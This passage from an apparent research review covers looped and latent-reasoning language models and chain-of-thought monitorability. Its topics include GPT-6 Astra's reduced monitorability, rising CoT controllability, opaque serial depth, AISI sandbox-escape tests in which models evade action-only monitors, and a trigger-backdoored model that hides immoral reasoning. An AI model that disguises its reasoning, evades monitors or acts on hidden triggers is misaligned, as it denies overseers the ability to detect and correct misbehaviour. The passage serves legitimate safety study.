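| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| FPRM | 7 million | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% | 6.2% |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

These results are strong for models of this size, but they are not the best available on ARC-AGI-2. URM, which has 14 million parameters, scored at least 16.0% on that benchmark in one attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, a far larger general model, scored 55% without written reasoning.

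The extreme depth in the paper's title adds little to the scores. In a separate test on a sample of the Sudoku puzzles, InfiLoop solved 90.9% after 1,872 layers, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.7% after 24,960. Its main achievement at that depth is avoiding a decline in accuracy. A retrained TRM solved 83.7% of the same puzzles after 24,960 layers, so plain replacement doesn't always lead to the decline Li and colleagues found in their first experiment.

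Training on imperfect states is another possible remedy. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) describes a small puzzle model that trains partly on noisy versions of its own earlier predictions. The model beat TRM on all four tests. Lee and colleagues similarly used noise to extend their HOL Light chain to nine steps.

### Why Sudoku may be a favourable case

A solved Sudoku is a natural fixed point, a state that the next update should leave unchanged. A wrong board is also recognisable without the answer, because some row, column or box contains a repeated number. InfiLoop's scoring vector could learn to detect such conflicts, and its training compared the whole board with the one correct solution many times along the way.

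Open-ended text has no such test. A half-formed argument may be consistent and still wrong, and several continuations may be equally good. A looped language model can also settle on a state, as Huginn usually does, but this shows only that further loops have stopped changing its prediction. A connection that preserves settled states will also preserve any mistake the model has settled on.

A related method has had some success with text. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026), including several of InfiLoop's developers, built language models that carry a running average of earlier outputs from loop to loop, feed the input back in at each loop, and let different loops use different parts of the network. With roughly equal computation, a 700-million-parameter model did best with five loops. Its perplexity fell from 18.4 to 16.5, but its average accuracy on other tests rose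 only from 38.8% to 39.5%.

A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved from 42.4% to 47.7% as the number of loops rose to nine, but this comparison allowed the looped model far more computation. Both results come from models trained with the number of loops they used, so they are not evidence that a language model could run for thousands of extra loops, as InfiLoop can on Sudoku.

### Carrying the hidden state to the next token

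Huginn normally starts each token's loop from a new random state. Later positions can still use attention to draw on earlier ones, but the model doesn't carry one token's final state into the next token's loop. When Geiping and colleagues started each loop from the previous token's final state, the model settled one or two iterations sooner, even though it hadn't been trained this way.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, makes this connection permanent and has no loops within a token. The model writes a token as usual, then combines the token's embedding *e* with the hidden state *h* that produced it:

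next input = (*Ah*) ⊙ σ(*Be*)

*A* and *B* are learned matrices, and σ turns each number in *Be* into a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, so the token determines how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. Unlike Coconut, the model still writes every token, and it passes the hidden state forward along with the text. The extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass.

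Training is harder because each input now depends on the previous position's hidden state, while ordinary training processes all positions at once. Wang and colleagues use several passes over the same text. After an ordinary forward pass, they shift its hidden states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens and run every position again in parallel. Each later pass repeats this with the new states, so *k* passes train the model on feedback over *k* − 1 tokens.

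To limit computation, the researchers used one pass for 75% of the training, two for 22% and three for 3%. The average is 1.28 passes, so training took about 28% more computation than using one pass throughout. The three-pass training kept the model's predictions stable even after 1,000 passes; without it, they became unstable when the researchers ran more passes than the model had trained on.

The main models had a billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The table shows the version with the most extra training, which took 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same text. All the models were further trained to follow instructions.

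| | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% |

Turning feedback on improved all four scores with the same weights, so the model did use the hidden state. Wang and colleagues estimate that their models match or approach ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. Since training also took 1.28 to 1.5 times as much computation, the advantage for equal computation is smaller than it appears in the table.

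Before instruction training, feedback often made written solutions shorter, as expected if the hidden state carried some of the intermediate work. The effect was weaker after instruction training, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to go back to writing out every step. A follow-up design, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), also passes the outputs of individual deeper layers to shallower layers at the next position.

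Feedback carries a full vector from one pass to the next, instead of just one token. This creates a path from token to token that never goes through text, which increases the model's opaque serial depth. The longest possible calculation doesn't get much longer, because an ordinary model already starts a new pass from each written token.

The model may make little use of long stretches of that path. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the model's stored keys and values for four written solutions, averaging 420 tokens, from the text alone. After three parallel passes, the reconstructions were within about 1.2% of the originals and gave the same next-token prediction at 99.88% of positions. Three passes can carry a hidden state forward by only two tokens, so the close match suggests that, in these solutions, the model rarely depended on an unwritten chain much longer than two tokens.

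## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on the limit on what a transformer can do in one forward pass. When a task is too long to do without writing, the text serves as the model's working memory, and anyone who reads it sees part of the computation. On shorter tasks, the model can reach the answer before it writes anything, and its text may leave out what matters. It may still write down its plans, because it learned to write from people who do, but it doesn't have to. In a recorded talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak calls this luck. Ten years earlier, researchers expected AI agents to reason entirely in vectors, and people could then have judged the agents only by their behaviour.

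The advantage can disappear if fewer dangerous tasks require models to write anything, or if models gain control over what their text reveals. Korbak and colleagues list several developments that could cause either change, including training that rewards reasoning for how it looks, long reinforcement learning that lets the text drift away from ordinary language, and architectures that reason in latent space. They recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

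### What OpenAI has confirmed

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, Astra, with recurrent depth, also called looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the claim to one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning that people can't read. According to Fortune (2026), only part of the model uses the method, which can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt.

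Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting". In his statement, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), he said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to that statement.

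| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra loops some of its layers | Anonymous source; OpenAI has not denied it |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the reasoning readable | The same news report |
| Astra runs three or four loops | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | OpenAI's own tests |

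OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert Pachocki's ratio into a number of layers or loops. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides of the dispute had worked on the 2025 paper. Pachocki was a co-author, and so was Ryan Greenblatt, who said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

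### Lower monitorability in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, compares three kinds of monitor. One reads only the chain of thought, another reads only the model's actions and their results, and the third reads all of these. OpenAI uses the third kind to monitor Astra in practice. The main measure is recall, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches.

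Recall, the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches, does not account for false alarms. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), an earlier OpenAI paper, therefore multiplies recall by the share of innocent cases the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 95% of innocent cases scores 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

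The card's main result, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, is that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor could read everything. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. If Astra were harder to monitor only because it writes less, the difference should mostly disappear between outputs of equal length.

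OpenAI also measured CoT controllability, which is how reliably a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning. A low score is good for oversight because it suggests the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

Some of the results are also reassuring. OpenAI gave Astra a second mathematics problem alongside its main task, and a monitor that read everything detected the extra work every time. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

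OpenAI concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This applies Korbak and colleagues' argument to one model. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the limit isn't fixed. Astra can solve much longer tasks without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, so more tasks now fall within that limit. OpenAI warns in the system card that similar losses in future models would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

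### Measuring depth between readable steps

Pachocki's statement is about depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure depth as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written token.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as interpretable. Redwood Research counts a point in the computation only if it meets three conditions:

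- Training first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every possible output still has a meaning that comes from that training.
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats the output as some other kind of data.

A continuous thought fails the second condition because almost none of the vectors a network can produce correspond to a token. Mixtures of tokens also fail. A token still qualifies after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the text becomes illegible. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants a measure that developers can calculate from a model's design before training it.

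To count steps, Redwood Research treats the model as a circuit in which every operation combines two numbers into one. Adding up 8,192 numbers then takes 13 rounds, because each round halves how many are left. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

where width is the number of entries in each hidden state, context length is in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The terms in the bracket correspond to four long sums over the hidden state in each layer, one sum over the positions that attention draws on, and some smaller operations.

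For example, a model might have 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the whole model has a depth of 64 × 86 = 5,504. The next table shows how changing one property of this model affects its depth.

| Change | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,504 |
| Context eight times as long | 5,696 |
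| Hidden states twice as wide | 5,760 |
| All layers run twice | 11,008 |
| Six chained continuous thoughts | 33,024 |
| Hidden state fed back over 1,000 tokens | about 5.5 million |

The depth stays at 5,504 even when a model writes a thousand tokens of ordinary reasoning, because every token interrupts the path. Six continuous thoughts multiply the depth by six because nothing readable comes between them. (The pass that then writes the first token of the answer would add another 5,504.) The last row corresponds to the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues, whose hidden state bypasses the written tokens.

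That row also shows a limitation of opaque serial depth, which measures the longest chain a model *could* use. Wang and colleagues found that their model rarely seemed to depend on an unwritten chain much longer than two tokens. Redwood Research also admits that the figure for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is too high because the model has long sequences of operations that do very little computation.

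Redwood Research says that no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. A looped model is not necessarily unusually deep, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once.

### How much depth is too much?

A threshold for serial operations means little unless we know how the operations are counted, because different methods give very different numbers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites the researcher Fabien Roger, who would no longer say that an AI reasons mainly in text once it can perform more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. By Roger's count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the model would need 250 loops to reach the threshold. Redwood Research's formula gives GPT-3 a depth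 of about 8,000, so 13 loops would be enough.

Pachocki's ratio avoids part of this problem, since running the same layers twice would double the depth under most methods of measuring it. But we can't tell from the ratio whether it is safe for a much more capable model to have twice GPT-4's depth.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that such limits offer much protection. He asked experts in circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of limited size and depth can compute. So far they agree that a depth limit rules out very little unless it is very low, and Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

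His point is about what shallow circuits can compute in principle. Training may never find those computations, and current models still do far better on many tasks when they write out their reasoning. Still, his point means that knowing a model's depth is no substitute for testing what it can do without writing.

### Did looping cause the decline?

Pachocki wrote that monitorability is getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

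A factor of two in depth could have a large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a finding from the time-horizon study by Ward and colleagues that about 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would make the horizon about six times as long (2 raised to the power ln 2/ln 1.3). The estimate is shaky because the models compared also differed in other ways, and a repeated layer helps less than a new one. Even so, the factor of two doesn't by itself show that looping had little effect.

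The cleanest experiment comes from a much smaller model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, and a research version in which the number of loops can vary. Since the research version uses the same weights at every loop count, any change in its results must come from the loops. Its time horizon without chain of thought rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. When it did use chain of thought, its reasoning became shorter but remained legible, and its results on sabotage tests showed no upward trend.

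So looping alone can more than double the horizon, at least in one small model. As a rough comparison, Astra's best-guess horizon of 15 to 40 minutes is 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's three minutes. Both models date from 2026, so at the usual rate of one doubling every 373 days, the general trend would account for a factor of at most 1.6. Multiplying that by 2.3 for looping gives about 3.7, or a horizon of 11 minutes.

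That is a little short of the best guess, but the shortfall is far smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-5.5's horizon alone. The factor of 2.3 may also be too high, because a model trained to loop is probably worse at a single pass than an ordinary model. Or it may be too low, if Astra runs more loops or uses them better.

Astra's results on different kinds of task are also inconclusive. Its perfect score on lookups of up to ten hops fits the idea that repeated layers help a model recall linked facts. But its scores on Sudoku and KenKen stayed low. We would expect a model with much more usable depth to do better on these puzzles, because both can require many steps that depend on each other.

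Looping explains the other half of the decline poorly. Extra loops let a model compute more before each token, but that doesn't clearly explain why controllability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. At most, the evidence supports the claim that looping contributed to Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning, and it probably wasn't the only cause of that ability.

### Perplexity, reinforcement learning and generated data

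In November, Pachocki and colleagues published OpenAI's own study of the causes. They looked at no-CoT capability and CoT controllability separately, as two indirect measures of monitorability, and found that different parts of training affected them:

| | What raised it |
|---|---|
| No-CoT capability | Lower perplexity in the base model, and some changes in architecture |
| CoT controllability | Reinforcement learning and model-generated data, in some cases |

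A base model is a language model after pretraining on text and before reinforcement learning, and lower perplexity means that it predicts text better. The link with unwritten reasoning makes sense because people often leave out their working, so pretraining repeatedly rewards models for doing it without writing it down. Suppose a web page says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, then immediately gives the total as 72. A model can predict the 72 with confidence only if it does the sum before writing anything.

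This finding is more awkward for OpenAI than a problem with looping would have been. A developer can choose not to loop its layers, but no company is likely to give up better text prediction, the central aim of pretraining. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale toward more intelligent systems, though they describe both measures as imperfect.

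The study only partly supports Pachocki's September statement. It confirmed that monitorability can fall without any change in architecture, but it also found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without text.

The finding about reinforcement learning differs from OpenAI's March 2026 report that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Control increased somewhat with model size, but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. On that evidence, more reinforcement learning should have made Astra worse at controlling its reasoning. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards and what data it uses. But developers can no longer assume that further training will keep controllability low.

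*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects further evidence that better perplexity consistently comes with better no-CoT performance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released perplexity scores for their pretrained models. draganover argues that every frontier developer should also publish how these scores relate to its models' no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. draganover also argues that architectural changes such as looping can raise no-CoT ability further.

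The two causes are hard to separate because looping also lowers perplexity. Schwethelm and colleagues found that a looped model predicted text as well as a larger ordinary one, so part of looping's effect would appear in the data as an effect of perplexity. A fair test would compare how much Astra can do without writing with what its perplexity alone predicts. The prediction would have to come from models without loops, since including Astra would pull the trend line toward its result and make the gap look smaller.

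### Loop counts that could rise later

Greenblatt worries mainly about what looping makes possible. He replied to Pachocki that the statement about depth is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could readily improve Astra's performance by running it with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training. He also asked whether the model already showed an unusually large jump in unwritten reasoning, and whether its design would make it natural to increase depth greatly in a later model.

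An ordinary transformer has no simple setting that adds layers after training. Making it deeper means training a deeper model, which is slower and more expensive. A looped model might be trained with few loops to save time and money, then run with many.

Small models give mixed evidence on whether that works. Ouro got worse beyond the four loops it was trained with, but Huginn still worked at 64. The variable-loop version of Inkling 2 Mini kept improving on a test of serial reasoning up to ten loops, twice the number it was trained with. More loops did not improve its scores on tests of factual knowledge.

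The extra computation currently discourages developers from using more loops. The larger looped models with published designs use few loops, and Loopie has only two. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, gives another example in a note on the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes brought almost no benefit and made training much slower. If the same holds for much larger models, there is little reason to train with dozens of loops, but nobody outside the large companies has tested this at Astra's scale.

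In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) disagrees with the premise that looping is what hides reasoning. He argues that reusing layers adds computation in hidden states before the next token, exactly as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an introduction to a Chinese translation of the article, he thinks stronger models need less scratch work because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

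This explains well why a chain of thought gets shorter, since a model that gets a step right the first time can leave out abandoned attempts and corrections, which take up a lot of space. It doesn't explain the big rise in controllability. It also doesn't fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor at most output lengths, unless a stronger model also leaves out more steps per token it writes.

The comparison with Luna is also less reassuring than Raschka suggests. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. So choosing Sol over Luna may well reduce oversight somewhat. If Raschka is right about the cause, this loss comes from greater capability, and avoiding loops would not prevent it.

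Raschka may be right that looping explains little about Astra, and Greenblatt may also be right that it makes a much deeper successor easier to build. Some of OpenAI's critics also care about the precedent. Hashim reports that they think no company should risk weakening readable reasoning even slightly for the sake of performance, because competitors may then go further.

Redwood Research proposes that companies publish the opaque serial depth of their models. This would address part of Greenblatt's concern, particularly if companies reported both the depth they use and the greatest depth at which the model still works well. They could publish these figures without revealing the rest of the design.

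### The AI Security Institute's December results

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release, so its results provide a check on what developers report about themselves. In May 2026, it described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are now weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

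According to the AI Security Institute, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI found the same two changes in Astra.

The institute's evidence on Astra itself has gaps. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute did not have time to finish testing how monitorable Astra is when it works as an agent, and Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems during training. If it did, it would partly be remembering answers, and the institute's estimate of how long a problem Astra can solve without writing would be too high.

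The institute's tests suggest that watching only what models do would not be enough if their reasoning became less informative. Researchers told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. When a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones had. The institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

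## Monitoring a model that reasons in hidden states

When a model writes out less of its reasoning, as Astra does, an overseer with full access can still record its hidden states. Researchers have three main ways to extract information from these states. All three have had some success, but showing that the model used the extracted information is harder.

### Projection, probes and descriptions

**Vocabulary projection**, also called the logit lens, multiplies a hidden state by the vocabulary matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training, and the overseer doesn't have to know what to look for. But it misses anything that no single token expresses, and it works poorly in early layers. An overseer who reads the top ten tokens for each of six hidden states also has 60 tokens to choose from, enough to piece together a calculation that the model never did.

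A **probe** is a small classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. For a state *z*, a simple probe computes σ(*w* · *z* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned during training and σ converts the sum into a probability. A probe takes little compute to run and can detect properties that no single word describes. However, it detects only what it was trained to detect, and it may learn a feature that only correlates with the target. For example, if all the dishonest examples in its training data concern money, it may detect mentions of money instead of dishonesty.

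**A verbaliser** is a second language model that takes the hidden state as input and describes it in sentences. It can express more than a list of tokens and doesn't need a question in advance. But it can make up plausible details. It can also infer what text the first model was reading, in which case its description may reflect its own inferences from that text rather than the first model's.

### Finding a written solution in the thoughts

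In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used projection to search for entire solutions. They studied GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B versions of both Coconut and CODI, each using six thoughts, and compared them with models that wrote out their reasoning or answered directly. They tested the models on GSM8K and the two logic tests, ProntoQA and ProsQA.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models needed their latent thoughts by ending the latent mode early and checking whether the answer changed. On the logic tests, the latent models rarely needed any thoughts, which agrees with the causal audits of Coconut. On GSM8K, the GPT-2 versions first reached their final answer after about half of their thoughts.

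To find out why latent models had done so well at logic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that every mode had the same training data. Coconut then scored the same on both logic tests with or without latent thoughts, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. The latent models' earlier advantage had probably come from training on written solutions, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions only in the GSM8K thoughts.

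In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. These are some of the highest-scoring tokens for each hidden state of Coconut with GPT-2 on this problem. The model fed the first six states back to itself as thoughts and produced the seventh when it processed the last thought.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
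| Tokens | 3, 10 | 30 | "whereas" | 5, 8 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The numbers fit the expected solution (10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70). To look for such patterns automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that starts from the last step of a known solution and works backwards. At each step, it checks whether the numbers being combined appear among the top ten tokens of earlier states. It ignores signs such as + and ×, which rarely appeared in the thoughts.

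When Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found the standard solution in 54% of problems. It found any of several valid solutions in 65%, and in 93% when it could also take numbers from the question. For the other three models, it found a valid solution in 65–71% of correctly answered problems with numbers from the question but only 8–17% without them, because those models' thoughts mostly showed results and not the numbers used to calculate them. When the answers were wrong, the program found a valid solution in 24–36% of problems with numbers from the question.

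Under the generous rule, a two-step problem may need only one intermediate number to appear, since the question supplies the rest. As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five random solutions from other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one of them in only 2–8% of cases. This rules out that the lists would match almost any solution. But solutions to other problems usually involve different numbers, so a wrong solution to the same problem would have been a harder test.

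A second program works without a known solution. It takes the top number in a thought, proposes a calculation that could have produced it, and tests that calculation by changing the question. If a thought shows 30 and the proposed calculation is 10 × 3, changing 10 minutes to 12 in the question should change the 30 to 36. The program makes three such changes for each step. On 460 suitable problems, it found a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2 when each step had to pass one test, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

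It found solutions up to 62 percentage points less often for wrong answers than for correct ones, so a missing solution could warn a monitor that an answer may be wrong. The share it found also fell by up to 49 points when Coconut used the larger Llama-3.2-1B instead of GPT-2, while CODI's results changed by no more than eight points.

### Immoral reasoning behind a moral answer

A wrong sum is less worrying than a harmful plan. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested whether a probe can find signs of one when the model's output looks harmless. The test uses MoralChain, a set of 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee trained GPT-2 on these with Coconut's curriculum and added two artificial trigger tokens, T and O, to some of the prompts:

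| Trigger | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

GPT-4o classified the actions in the last column, using a prompt whose classifications matched known labels about 92% of the time. A model that has received T still behaves well but would usually behave badly if O were added. Ramjee calls such a model "armed", a definition that doesn't require interpreting the vectors.

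For each of six thoughts, Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with O alone, two cases in which the actions differ. Ramjee then tested the probes on distinguishing prompts with T alone from prompts with no trigger, two cases in which the actions look alike. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Thought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
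| Accuracy | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral in its early thoughts and suppresses it later, so monitors should concentrate on the early thoughts. A simpler explanation is that the probes detect T in the prompt. Ramjee's design prevents them from relying on O, but T appears on only one side of each comparison, so a probe that detected nothing but T would also pass. The trace of a prompt token could easily fade over six thoughts too. Testing a third trigger that doesn't affect the model's reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

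The accuracy would also be too low for screening rare cases. If one case in a thousand were armed and the first probe were right 89.4% of the time on both armed and unarmed cases, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct. And a real overseer would have no trigger for producing labelled examples.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, compares ways of monitoring written and latent reasoning. The monitor has to decide whether a model relied on a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is 1020". A model counts as relying on the hint if it gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor is given only the version with the hint.

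The hints in the test were correct. Wrong hints would have made the task too easy. The latent models rarely give a particular wrong answer on their own, so a monitor could simply check whether the answer matched the hint.

All four models came from Llama-3.2-1B. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning and one used CODI. The fourth used SIM-CoT, which extends CODI by training a decoder to reconstruct one written step from each thought. The tasks were GSM8K and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. At first, some of the models did not follow hints. On GSM8K, a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained every model further until it gave the hinted answer over 90% of the time, and tested versions from throughout this training.

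The table shows average AUC, the measure used in the HOL Light experiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The text monitor is a language model trained to read what the monitored model writes. The latent models write only the answer, and a second version of their monitor also reads the top ten tokens for each thought. The probe reads the hidden states at the answer.

| | GSM8K: text | GSM8K: with projected thoughts | GSM8K: probe | ECQA: text | ECQA: with projected thoughts | ECQA: probe |
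|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Written reasoning helped with monitoring in arithmetic because it often contradicted the answer. In one example, the model worked out 80 and then answered 60, the hinted number. The reasoning contradicted the answer in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On ECQA, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of the others, because it is easy to write a plausible justification for almost any answer to an everyday question.

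Projected thoughts made up most of the difference on GSM8K but added nothing on ECQA. SIM-CoT's decoder did no better, even though its training is meant to make each thought readable. On ECQA, it described every thought with a phrase beginning "People". For a GSM8K problem about newspapers, it produced 1980 − 198 = 1710, which is wrong and isn't a step in solving the problem.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the model writes out its reasoning. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that latent reasoning is readable. The probe relied mostly on the answer token, and it worked at least as well on the model that did no intermediate reasoning. Relying on a hint evidently leaves a trace that a probe can detect by the time the model answers, but that trace reveals little about the steps between the hint and the answer.

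Whether the model reasoned in text or in hidden states made more difference when the monitors were tested on a new set of questions. In arithmetic, the probes' AUC fell by at most 0.05. On a new set of everyday questions, it fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for written reasoning, but from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53 for SIM-CoT. Checking whether SIM-CoT's answer matched the hint worked better than the probe, with an AUC of 0.63.

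### Thoughts that learned from text

The latent models in all three experiments had at most about a billion parameters, and their training started from written steps, so it isn't surprising if their latent thoughts resemble those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projection may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Huginn, which learned to loop during pretraining, may be a case where it fails.

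The training also did not reward these models for being hard to read. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that training against a monitor can teach models to disguise their written reasoning, and that attacks can defeat probes on hidden states. None of these three experiments put continuous thoughts under such pressure, so their results are closer to a best case for the overseer.

### Describing the states of larger models

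Evidence from larger models comes from ordinary transformers, which also compute a good deal between tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalisers for three of Anthropic's models, up to Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody can write the correct description of a hidden state for a verbaliser to learn from. The researchers therefore added a second model, the reconstructor, which has to recover the state from the description alone:

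state *h* → description → reconstructed state *ĥ*

The two models train together to reduce ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². They first learn from Claude's summaries of ordinary text, so that the descriptions start out readable. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average state and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

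That score compares vectors, not the claims in a description, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. A false description could still help the reconstructor find the right vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, simple probes were better at classifying the same states.

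Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not reduce them. Most were wrong in detail but right about the theme. For a passage on Korean history, for example, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise looking for repeated themes.

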